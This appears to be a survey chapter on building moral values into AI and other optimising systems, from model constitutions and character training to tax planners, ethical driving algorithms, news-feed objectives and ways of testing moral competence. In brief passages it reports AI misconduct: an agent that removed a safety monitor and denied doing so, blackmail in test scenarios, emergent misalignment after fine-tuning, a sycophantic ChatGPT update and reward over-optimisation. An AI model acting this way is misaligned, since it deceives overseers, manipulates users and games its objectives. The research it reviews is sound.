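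| Conflicts | Safety, ethics, company guidelines and helpfulness, in that order but weighed together | The instruction with the higher authority prevails |

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are hard to argue a model out of. They therefore use rules where errors would be severe, where judgment may be unreliable or where flexibility would invite manipulation. Elsewhere they prefer judgment, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. Their priorities are ordered less strictly than those in Alcaraz's taxis. Higher priorities should usually win, but lower ones still count even when the higher ones aren't tied.

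Human oversight is the main exception to this trust in judgment. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate oversight even when Claude is confident that ethics requires it, because training may have given the model bad values without anyone noticing, and a model with bad values would also be confident in its judgment. This limit is sensible, but it makes Anthropic's most important safeguard work much more like a rule than a virtue.

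OpenAI gives moral judgment a smaller role. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue independently. OpenAI argues that if models chose which instructions to obey based on their view of the social good, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone. A model should therefore help with a tobacco company's business plan without first demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI still settles some moral questions when it writes the hard rules and defaults, but people can read and dispute those in advance.

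The October version relies somewhat more on judgment. Its five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI now wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address". This judgment is mostly about what people want. If a user is about to send an angry email, for instance, the model may point out that they could regret it, but shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision.

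Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and concluded that the five values are still rules of action, so the contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, grown. OpenAI had removed passages on loving humanity and being curious and classed this as a reduction in style guidance, but Mowshowitz thinks these were never matters of style. A virtue ethicist would agree, because in virtue ethics a helpful act done without care for the person lacks something important. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

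The companies reveal only part of how they use these texts in training. Anthropic uses its constitution to create synthetic training data and rank responses, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). OpenAI treats its Spec as a description of the behaviour it wants and uses different techniques for different parts. It says one of these, deliberative alignment, helps but does not fully prevent models from learning the right answers for the wrong reasons. With the October version, OpenAI also mentioned new methods for teaching the core values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company will share the results later.

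Both companies admit that their models fall short of the documents. OpenAI disclosed the week before the new Spec came out that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Reasons compared with examples

In an interview with Valentine (2026), *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Askell argued that developers should at least teach models to be good the way we teach people. Parents give children reasons as well as examples. Askell and colleagues think reasons matter because a model draws broad conclusions about itself from narrow training. If it learns to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't help the user, it may conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user.

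There is good evidence that what a model learns from training examples can depend on the apparent reason for the behavior they show. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the code the same but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a class.

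Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* tested whether reasons also improve training in good conduct, using scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone. Training on good responses lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while adding ethical deliberation to the same responses lowered it to 3%, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas, with no blackmail scenarios, was as effective as training on roughly 84 million tokens of scenarios that imitated the test.

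The deliberation added text about ethics as well as reasons, so a comparison with equally long but poor reasoning would make the result more convincing. Anthropic reports a finding that is harder to dismiss. Some training lowered misconduct on the main tests but did not improve the results of a separate automated audit. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved alignment more widely, even though this material looked nothing like the tests.

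*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why examples alone can mislead. A model that learns to recommend second-hand bicycles could be learning to value thrift or the environment. Li and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification, between the general training on text and the fine-tuning on conduct. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then acquire different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed.

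The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* reports that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning both together was not enough. Specifications that explained their rules also generalised better than bare lists of rules, which models tended to reinterpret. This supports Anthropic's style of writing. But documents that can steer models trained on the same examples towards different values can also steer them towards bad ones, so the method makes the content of the documents more important.

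*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) introduces a constitution even earlier, at the beginning of a model's training on text. The resulting models chose better actions in moral dilemmas the training had not targeted. They also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values, while the comparison models put learning and creativity first. The models were much smaller than commercial ones, so it is not yet known how much an early start adds at full scale.

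Other work trains a model to make its stated principles match its conduct. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewarded this match and found that it improved even for principles outside the training data. A model can become consistent by behaving better or by describing its bad behaviour more accurately. The second makes the model easier to oversee but no more virtuous.

Examples without stated principles can have broad effects too. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models to react as an ordinary person with a particular belief would when talking to a counsellor. The belief carried over to every other role tested, at 44–88% of its original strength. Models with the belief that they were worthless also became less likely to state a need of their own. Reactions reveal more about how a person sees a situation than a record of their actions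 does, so the contrast between reasons and examples may not be the useful one.

Because training can have broad effects, training a model on one value may also strengthen or weaken others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) measures this by training models on one value at a time and testing how well they then follow the rest. The aim is to predict these effects before training, using the model's internal representations of values.

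### Character training in open models

Outsiders can't repeat the companies' experiments, but *Open Character Training* (2025), by Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, gives a public version of the method. The researchers wrote short constitutions in the first person for 11 characters, including a humorous one, a deeply caring one and a malevolent one. They trained three small open models in two stages:

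1. A stronger model answers prompts while following the constitution, and the small model answers without it. Training by DPO makes the small model prefer the first kind of answer.
2. The small model writes about its own character and holds conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tune it on the results.

The researchers tested the outcome by looking at which traits a model chose to express, since a model can describe a character that it doesn't act on. The trained characters withstood attempts to break them better than characters created by a prompt, and the models' general abilities barely changed. This is useful evidence that the traits are stable, as virtue ethicists require of character traits, but not that they are virtues, because the method also worked for malevolence. A persona that resists every change isn't clearly desirable either, since developers may need to correct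 it.

### Constitutions drafted by the public

If a constitution can shape a model this much, it matters who writes it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft one. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

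The researchers selected statements by multiplying the rates of agreement in the different opinion groups found in the votes. With two groups of equal size, a statement that 60% of each group supports scores 0.36, while one with 90% support in one group and 30% in the other scores 0.27, although both have the same total support. As with the Nash product, high support in one group does not easily make up for low support in another. The rule favours common ground and leaves out disputed questions, such as whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty.

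About half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own at the time. The public version placed more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour to promote than bad behaviour to avoid. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution:

- The two did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless.
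- The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a test of stereotypes.
- Its political leanings were similar to those of the other model.
- On contentious topics it more often reframed the question in a positive way, where the other model tended to refuse.

The lower bias fits the public's emphasis on impartiality, so the text probably had some effect. But the researchers had to merge statements and reword them as instructions for a model, which gave them considerable influence over the result. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. They mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and the company revised some passages where they did not. The survey reached beyond one country, but participants were reacting to a document OpenAI had already written, and the company decided which objections to accept.

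## Trials in tax design, driving and recommendation

Taxes, cars and news feeds distribute benefits and burdens among people whose interests compete. Researchers have built moral objectives for tax policy and driving and tested them mostly in simulation. Companies have tried their own measures of what is good for users on hundreds of millions of people. In every case, the designers had to reduce a moral idea to quantities a program could measure.

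### A planner that sets taxes

High taxes pay for redistribution but discourage work. The standard formula for balancing the two comes from the economist Emmanuel Saez. It computes tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from their elasticity, which measures how strongly income responds to tax. The formula assumes that each person decides once how much to work, and that this decision doesn't affect anyone else's income.

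In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) replaced the formula with a planner trained by reinforcement learning. In their simulated economy, four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. An agent's reward rises with its coins after tax and falls with its labour. The planner sets the tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally. Because the agents and the planner keep changing each other's incentives, the agents train under random taxes before the planner starts to optimise.

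The researchers tried two objectives for the planner. One is equality times productivity, where equality is 1 if everyone has the same number of coins. An economy with an equality of 0.6 and 850 coins scores 510, while one with an equality of 0.5 and 1,000 coins scores 500. The other is an average of the agents' utilities, each weighted by the inverse of income before tax. The table shows how much better the planner did than the Saez formula on an open map.

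| Objective | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |
| Income-weighted utility | over 8% | over 2% |

In a simpler economy that met Saez's assumptions, the planner set nearly the same tax rates as his formula, which is good evidence that the training works. The assumptions fail in the larger economy. When the tax on high incomes rose there, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, so the poorest agents earned less, even though they were far below that tax bracket.

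Zheng and colleagues gave the Saez formula whichever elasticity produced the best results, so their choice of elasticity did not put it at a disadvantage. But Saez did not design the formula to maximise equality times productivity, which may account for part of the 12%.

The learned tax rates were highest on middle incomes, and the richer agents learned to lower their taxes by shifting income between years. For example, if the rate is 20% up to 39 coins, 60% from there to 160, and 10% above that, an agent that earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 148.8 in total. If it earns 300 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays 94.4. The planner still outperformed the other tax systems.

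Both objectives leave out something that matters morally. Equality times productivity does not include labour, so the planner gains nothing by sparing people exhausting work if they would earn less. The second objective, which the researchers call utilitarian, gives an agent with an income of 10 ten times the weight of one with an income of 100, whereas classic utilitarians count everyone equally. The choice of objective also affects which existing system looks better. The Saez tax always beat a simplified version of US federal taxes on weighted utility, but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

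*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about the choice of welfare function. It adds that the results depend on people responding only with actions included in the simulation. Real taxpayers can move abroad, retire early or hide income. An earlier version of the project, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16% gain over other taxes in simulation and then tested a learned tax on paid human participants. There, the learned tax balanced equality and productivity only about as well as the Saez tax, though it did better on income-weighted welfare. The human trial supports Zheng and colleagues' caution that their results are not ready for use in real economies.

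### Redistribution by majority vote

The planner's designers decided what counts as a good economy. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, instead rewarded a policy for winning votes. Groups of four people played a public goods game in which the common fund grew by 60% and a redistribution policy divided it. One player got 10 coins per round, and the other three got equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each.

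The training had four steps:

1. Record how people play and vote.
2. Train neural networks to imitate them.
3. Train the redistribution policy to win as many of the imitators' votes as possible.
4. Test it on new players, add their data and repeat.

In the test, people played ten rounds under each of two policies, then voted on which one to use in a final, paid block. The researchers compared the learned policy with three familiar principles. In the table's example, the richer player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the poorer players have 2 each and contribute both, so the fund grows to 17.6.

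| Rival policy | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives | Votes for the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian: in proportion to contribution | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player in the example ends the round with 7.5 coins, less than the 10 they could have kept by contributing nothing. The learned policy also rewards people for the fraction they contribute, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It beat human referees too, with 63.3% of the vote, even though the referees had about an hour of training and earned money for each vote they won. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared where inequality was greatest, where it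 got 47.4% of the vote, close enough to half that chance could explain the difference.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting can sacrifice minorities, but consider the danger smaller here because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. Another of their experiments suggests that the richer player was safe for a different reason, which is that they could withhold their contributions. A minority with nothing to withhold would lack this protection. In that experiment, they trained a second policy on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. Under unequal endowments, this policy paid mainly the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, everyone lost out, and 57.2% of voters preferred the original policy.

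The game also leaves out people who cannot contribute. Every player has coins, so one who puts in little is always a free rider, and voters can punish free riders without harming anybody who is ill or out of work. The researchers also assigned the coins at random, so the richer player could not claim to have earned the extra coins. A policy that wins this vote may lose among taxpayers who think they deserve their incomes. Koster and colleagues present their method as a way to develop policies, which they would leave elected representatives to implement.

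### Sharing risk on the road

A self-driving car distributes risk even in ordinary driving, such as when it overtakes a cyclist, though public debate about the ethics of these cars has concentrated on unavoidable crashes. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) puts this everyday risk into a formula. At each time step, the car generates many possible paths, estimates the risk to each road user, and follows the path with the lowest cost, rather than learning a policy. It also discards any path above a maximum acceptable risk if a safer one exists.

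Risk is the probability of a collision times the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The cost of a path's risks is

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

with a weight w for each principle:

- J_B is the average risk to all road users, which represents utilitarianism.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which represents equal treatment.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. It represents John Rawls's concern for the worst-off.
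- J_R adds up each person's risk times their responsibility for it, from 0 to just below 1. Subtracting it gives less weight to the safety of someone who breaks traffic rules.

Geisslinger and colleagues say the last term, J_R, never makes the car try to endanger anyone. The formula as printed doesn't guarantee this, because J_B is an average and J_R is a sum. With four road users, J_B includes a quarter of a cyclist's risk. If the cyclist is 50% responsible, J_R subtracts half of that risk, so on these two terms alone, a path scores better the more it endangers the cyclist. Dividing J_R by the number of road users fixes this. The simulated traffic could not react to the car, so the tests left out responsibility and the error did not affect their results.

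The researchers first tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, giving the other three principles equal weight. It exposed the car to similar risk as a selfish planner did, but exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The researchers later took the weights from an online survey of 247 people, whose mean weights were 53% for average risk, 35% for the greatest harm and 12% for equality. The table shows the total harm from simulated crashes with those weights, and with one principle at a time.

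| Planner | Harm to the car's occupants | Harm to others | Part of it to pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 12.3 | 16.4 | 7.8 | 28.7 |
| Selfish | 9.0 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 15.5 |
| Average risk only | 9.3 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 14.9 |
| Equality only | 14.7 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 20.2 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.3 | 11.7 | 5.1 | 27.9 |
| Survey weights | 9.5 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 15.2 |

Most of the reduction in harm came from considering risk at all, even selfishly. The ethical weights lowered total harm by only another 2%, but more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

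The principle meant to protect the worst-off did badly on its own, leaving pedestrians and cyclists worse off than the selfish planner did. Because it leaves out probability, it ranks a near-certain injury of severity 0.8 as better than a one-in-a-million chance of an injury of severity 0.9. This mistranslates Rawls, who wanted basic institutions to favour the people with the worst prospects in life, since a person's prospects depend on how likely a harm is. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other.

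Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner estimates every risk from the car's own point of view. When the car cuts in from another driver's blind spot, its planner may correctly calculate that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver doesn't know that. Their own planner, which also doesn't learn, estimates how predictable the car is to others as well. In 683 simulated scenarios, balancing both points of view raised the car's risk by 7.5–8.7% compared with an egoistic planner and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4–22.3%. A purely altruistic version had the worst overall results because it put so much risk on the car.

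### Cars that learn

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, turned the planner's first three principles into a cost for reinforcement learning. Their agent maximises a driving reward subject to a limit on this cost. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so training replays them more often. Li and Okhrin trained the agent on 1,300 real traffic scenarios recorded by the company Waymo and tested it on 75 others. The table gives average risks under the strictest limit.

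| Agent | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Driving reward only | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Limit on risk to the car | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Limit on the ethical cost | 0.029 | 0.071 |

As with the planner, most of the benefit to others came from a selfish concern for risk. The additional gain from the ethical cost is less certain, because risks to others varied between scenarios by about as much as their average. Moral choices also remain in the driving reward. It deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road, and 10 for hitting another vehicle.

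In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the moral part of the reward from people. In 200 descriptions of imminent crashes, an agent could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. It chose the option with the fewest casualties in 42.5% of the test cases when its reward came mainly from human preferences between pairs of outcomes, and in 90.3% without human feedback. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that people reward self-sacrifice, and that the agent learned human ethics as people practise it.

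The evidence for that is weak. Only two people supplied the preferences. The trained agent never swerved left, although that was the right answer in half the cases, so an agent that always swerved left would have done better. A reward model that had learned its few examples badly could produce the same result. The study's version of Kantian ethics is also crude. It labels staying on course as correct in every scenario, but Kant's ban on using people merely as means does not require a driver to hit five people when an empty lane is available.

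Route choice is a simpler problem, because everyone's loss is in minutes. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) gives each automated car the reward

−(own travel time) − β × (delay caused to everyone else)

The program measures the delay by running the simulation again without the car. Suppose a shortcut saves a car 2 minutes and delays 30 drivers by 10 seconds each, or 5 minutes in total. With β = 0.3, the delay counts as 1.5 minutes, so the car takes the shortcut. It takes the longer route if β is above 0.4. At β = 1, other people's time counts as much as the car's own, as a utilitarian would want.

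An earlier paper, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), tested β = 0.3 on a real road network with 111 travellers, ten of them in automated cars. Average travel time fell across the whole system, and six of the ten automated cars also arrived sooner than they did with a selfish reward. The other four did not, so a purely selfish owner of one of them would have reason to turn social awareness off.

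### What a news feed maximises

A recommender system needs a number that represents the user's good. Engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent, is the easiest to record. Users can also say which posts they want to see. Well-being is closest to what matters, but it changes slowly, and it is hard to tell which of a thousand posts made someone's month worse.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with stated preference on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In a preregistered study, they compared the posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with those in a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Outside researchers had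 to ask users directly to establish that engagement failed by the users' own standard.

Milli and colleagues also explored ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but may have shown people more posts that agreed with their existing views. That is a drawback if well-being includes understanding one's neighbours, as an objective-list theorist might hold.

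Facebook aimed at well-being more directly in 2018, when it changed its feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", on the theory that talking with friends is better for people than passive scrolling. Internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 showed that a like earned 1 point and a substantial comment 30. A post with 100 likes therefore scored 100, while one with 10 likes and five substantial, angry comments scored 160. Facebook's own researchers had warned that the change rewarded outrage. The theory may well be right, but counting comments does not separate friendly exchanges from arguments.

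### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

Direct ratings can fail as well. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

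For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, and an extra signal, users' ratings, scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If both signals have a weight of 1, the honest reply wins by 1.5 to 1.4. If the weight on ratings rises to 2, the flattering reply wins by 2.2 to 2.0.

OpenAI did not catch the problem before the release. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. A small group of users liked the new model in a trial, but the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it was unlikely to catch a model that had learned to please raters. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, which it later called the wrong decision.

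The public noticed quickly, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports growing concern among users, AI experts and former executives. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user metrics look good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also concedes that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million weekly users.

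### Who chose the weights

| Case | Who chose the objective | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | The researchers | Other researchers, though nobody had to pay the taxes |
| Democratic AI | The researchers chose to maximise votes, and the players' votes did the rest | The players, by choosing between two policies |
| Trajectory planner | The researchers, then a survey | The survey's respondents, within the three principles offered |
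| Twitter and Facebook feeds | The companies | Auditors and employees, after the fact |
| ChatGPT update | OpenAI, partly through users' ratings | Users, by complaining in public |

People who took part in the measurement had little control over the objective. ChatGPT users' ratings helped make the model sycophantic, but nobody asked the users how much those ratings should count. The driving survey did ask about the weights, but most of its respondents were men and Germans were overrepresented. Averaging the answers also hid large disagreements about how much the worst case matters.

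ChatGPT's users could object effectively because the change was sudden and they could see it in their own conversations. Road users would find it harder to object, because the selfish and ethical planners choose almost the same path in any single scene, and the difference in injuries appears only over thousands of them. A cyclist who wanted to challenge a car's weights would need records from the whole fleet, which the manufacturer would hold.

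## Testing what the agent has learned

An agent can score highly on a moral reward despite three kinds of failure. The formula may misstate the theory, the formula's input signal may measure something other than what was intended, or the agent may have learned a habit that earns reward in training but does harm elsewhere. OpenAI's release tests similarly failed to detect the flattery in its ChatGPT update. It makes sense to check for the three failures in that order, because the early checks take little effort and a failure there makes later results hard to interpret.

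Suppose a clinic with too few appointments trains an assistant to hand them out. Its designers are prioritarians, who favour the worse off, so the moral reward is the sum of the square roots of the patients' welfare scores. The scores are patients' own ratings of their health, from 0 to 20.

### Does the formula match the theory?

This check needs no training. The tester picks cases where the theory's verdict is clear, writes the verdicts down, and only then calculates the scores, so that nobody can adjust a verdict to fit the formula. The table shows the welfare of two patients under two plans, and which plan each formula ranks higher.

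| Plan A | Plan B | Sum (utilitarian) | Sum of square roots (prioritarian) | Lowest (maximin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 4, 4 | A | A | A |
| 9, 1 | 5, 4 | A, by 10 to 9 | B, by 4.24 to 4 | B, by 4 to 1 |
| 16, 4 | 5, 5 | A, by 20 to 10 | A, by 6 to 4.47 | B, by 5 to 4 |

The top row would reveal a misplaced minus sign, but only the other two rows together distinguish between the theories, because each theory gives a different pair of verdicts on them. A tester should report results separately for cases where the theories disagree. If two theories disagree on only 10 of 100 test cases, a formula that expresses the wrong one still gets 90 right.

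The tester should also change details that the theory ignores. Swapping the two patients' welfare must not change the score under any of the three theories. If it does, the score depends on something else, such as the fee each patient pays. Calculating the score for a single case is enough to show that the formula for self-driving cars could favour endangering a cyclist, and that the formula based on moral foundations gave a bonus for hurting someone out of loyalty.

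Tests on single cases miss behaviour that emerges only when rewards add up over time. To find it, the tester can build a version of the clinic small enough to compute the best policy exactly, then examine what that policy does. If the reward penalises turning away urgent patients, the best policy may be to keep patients from being classed as urgent, which is called norm avoidance.

A theory's supporters sometimes disagree about a case, as utilitarians would about killing the wounded soldier. Testing a formula on such a case can show which version of the theory it expresses, but not that the formula is wrong.

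### Does the signal match the formula?

The clinic's formula takes welfare as its input, but the program receives a rating instead. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea in 1955 for qualities that nobody can observe directly.

Valid ratings should agree with other measures of the same thing, such as a nurse's assessment, and should predict the consequences of poor health, such as hospital admission. They should not depend on unrelated things, such as how much a patient writes. If the ratings correlate at 0.3 with nurses' assessments and at 0.6 with message length, the assistant will probably learn to favor patients who write long messages, even if the formula is good.

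Measurements of language models' moral views often fail checks of this kind. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about these judgments cannot be upheld. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a page by MINT, a research group on machine intelligence and normative theory, test designers define moral competence in different ways and so reach different conclusions about what models can do. A model that serves as a moral judge may be just as sensitive to wording. Before using one as a reward, a tester should rerun it with the wording, order and labels changed, and count how many verdicts flip.

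### Over-optimised rewards

A signal can pass these checks on ordinary cases and still fail once an agent learns to exploit its errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, because human ratings would have cost too much. The researchers trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

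They tracked how far each language model had moved from its original version by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is 0 if the two versions give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they differ more. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α sets the early gain and β sets how fast over-optimisation erodes it. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

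| Distance d | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 5 | 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 0 |

The proxy's score can keep rising after the gold reward has started to fall, so a rising training curve does not show that the agent is still improving. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance from it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods such as DPO, which do without a reward model, have the same problem and fit the same curve, and that correcting for the length of answers did not solve it.

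A newer result concerns the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain over the original model grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the divergence that training allows. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

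Because of the logarithm, more data helps only a little. On the simplest reading of the formula, doubling the best gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons. The safe divergence also grows slowly, from about 8 with 3,000 comparisons to 12.6 with 300,000. These experiments treat the gold model as correct by definition, so they cannot show whether anyone's labels express the right values.

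The tester can hold some human judgments out of training, score several saved versions of the agent against them, and keep the version that does best. These judgments need to come from a different source than the training signal, which was not the case for the ratings in OpenAI's trial of the ChatGPT update.

### Does the agent pursue the value elsewhere?

The most useful tests of a trained agent remove the moral reward, or change the situation so that the previously rewarded behaviour is no longer right.

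| What changes | Example at the clinic | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | A bonus for each slot filled, which favours quick, healthy patients | How much reward it takes to make the agent abandon the value |
| Partners | Patients who never complain | Whether the agent is fair only to people who can cause trouble |
| Environment | Handing out parcels at a food bank | Whether it learned to put the worse off first, or only a routine for clinics |
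| Labels | The codes for "urgent" and "routine" trade places | Whether it responds to meanings or to symbols |

The tester should raise the bonus in steps. If the assistant starts to neglect sick patients at the level the reward formula predicts, training worked as designed, and the clinic has to decide whether that level is acceptable. If it neglects them at a smaller bonus, it has learned to value their care less than the formula specifies. If it never neglects them, it may be firmly committed to their care, or it may not have noticed the bonus. A control case, where the assistant can earn the bonus without neglecting anyone, can show which explanation is right.

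Testing an agent in a new environment is informative only if its usual action is sometimes wrong there. An assistant that always offers the earliest appointment looks considerate until a patient needs time to fast before a blood test. Tests should also vary the labels for actions, as the swapped action words in the prisoner's dilemma showed. Some environments offer more opportunities for good conduct than others, so moral regret is a fairer score than raw moral reward.

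Every test also needs a comparison with the untrained model and with a model trained only on the task, preferably over several training runs. Even if an agent behaves well in all of 300 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 1% of the time. An agent that has 10,000 conversations a day could still misbehave in about 100 of them.

### Acceptable answers and the right reasons

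An assistant may give Jones the first slot because Jones is the sickest, or because Jones's name comes first. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (giving morally acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them because of morally relevant considerations). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know about their language from how they use it.

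The main difficulty is that a model may be reproducing patterns from its training data without reasoning about the case, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed their co-author Joshua May, explains that models have already been trained on the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them. The tests therefore need new questions that don't let a model guess what the questioner wants to hear. They should also vary each question in ways that matter morally and in ways that don't. For a question about lying to one's spouse, a test could change the reason for the lie to planning a surprise party, which can excuse it, or change the day of the week, which makes no moral difference.

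At the clinic, the tester can measure how often the assistant's decision changes when a patient's pain changes from mild to severe, and how often it changes when only the weekday changes. Suppose the decision should always change in the first case and never in the second. A competent assistant would score close to 100% on the first measure and close to 0% on the second. An assistant that always follows the order of the list would score 0% on both, so it would look consistent to a tester who varied only the weekday.

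Most test scenarios also point out the morally relevant facts, so the model doesn't have to find them. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) instead assess whether a model can find those facts, weigh them, connect them to moral reasons, reach a coherent judgment and notice when information is missing. A tester at the clinic could leave out whether a patient can travel and see whether the assistant asks.

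A model's stated reasons are weak evidence about its competence. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Models of all sizes overwhelmingly gave justifications typical of the top two stages, which few adults reach, and some chose actions that did not match their justifications. The paper suggests testing models with dilemmas in which the answer that sounds most high-minded conflicts with the logically correct action. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) challenges each step of a model's argument with critical questions, on the theory that an imitation of reasoning should break down under them.

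*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes judging competence by structural conditions instead of comparing a model's answers with human ones, which avoids having to choose whose answers are the standard. But a model can meet these conditions and still have terrible values, so such a test can't replace checking the formula against the theory.

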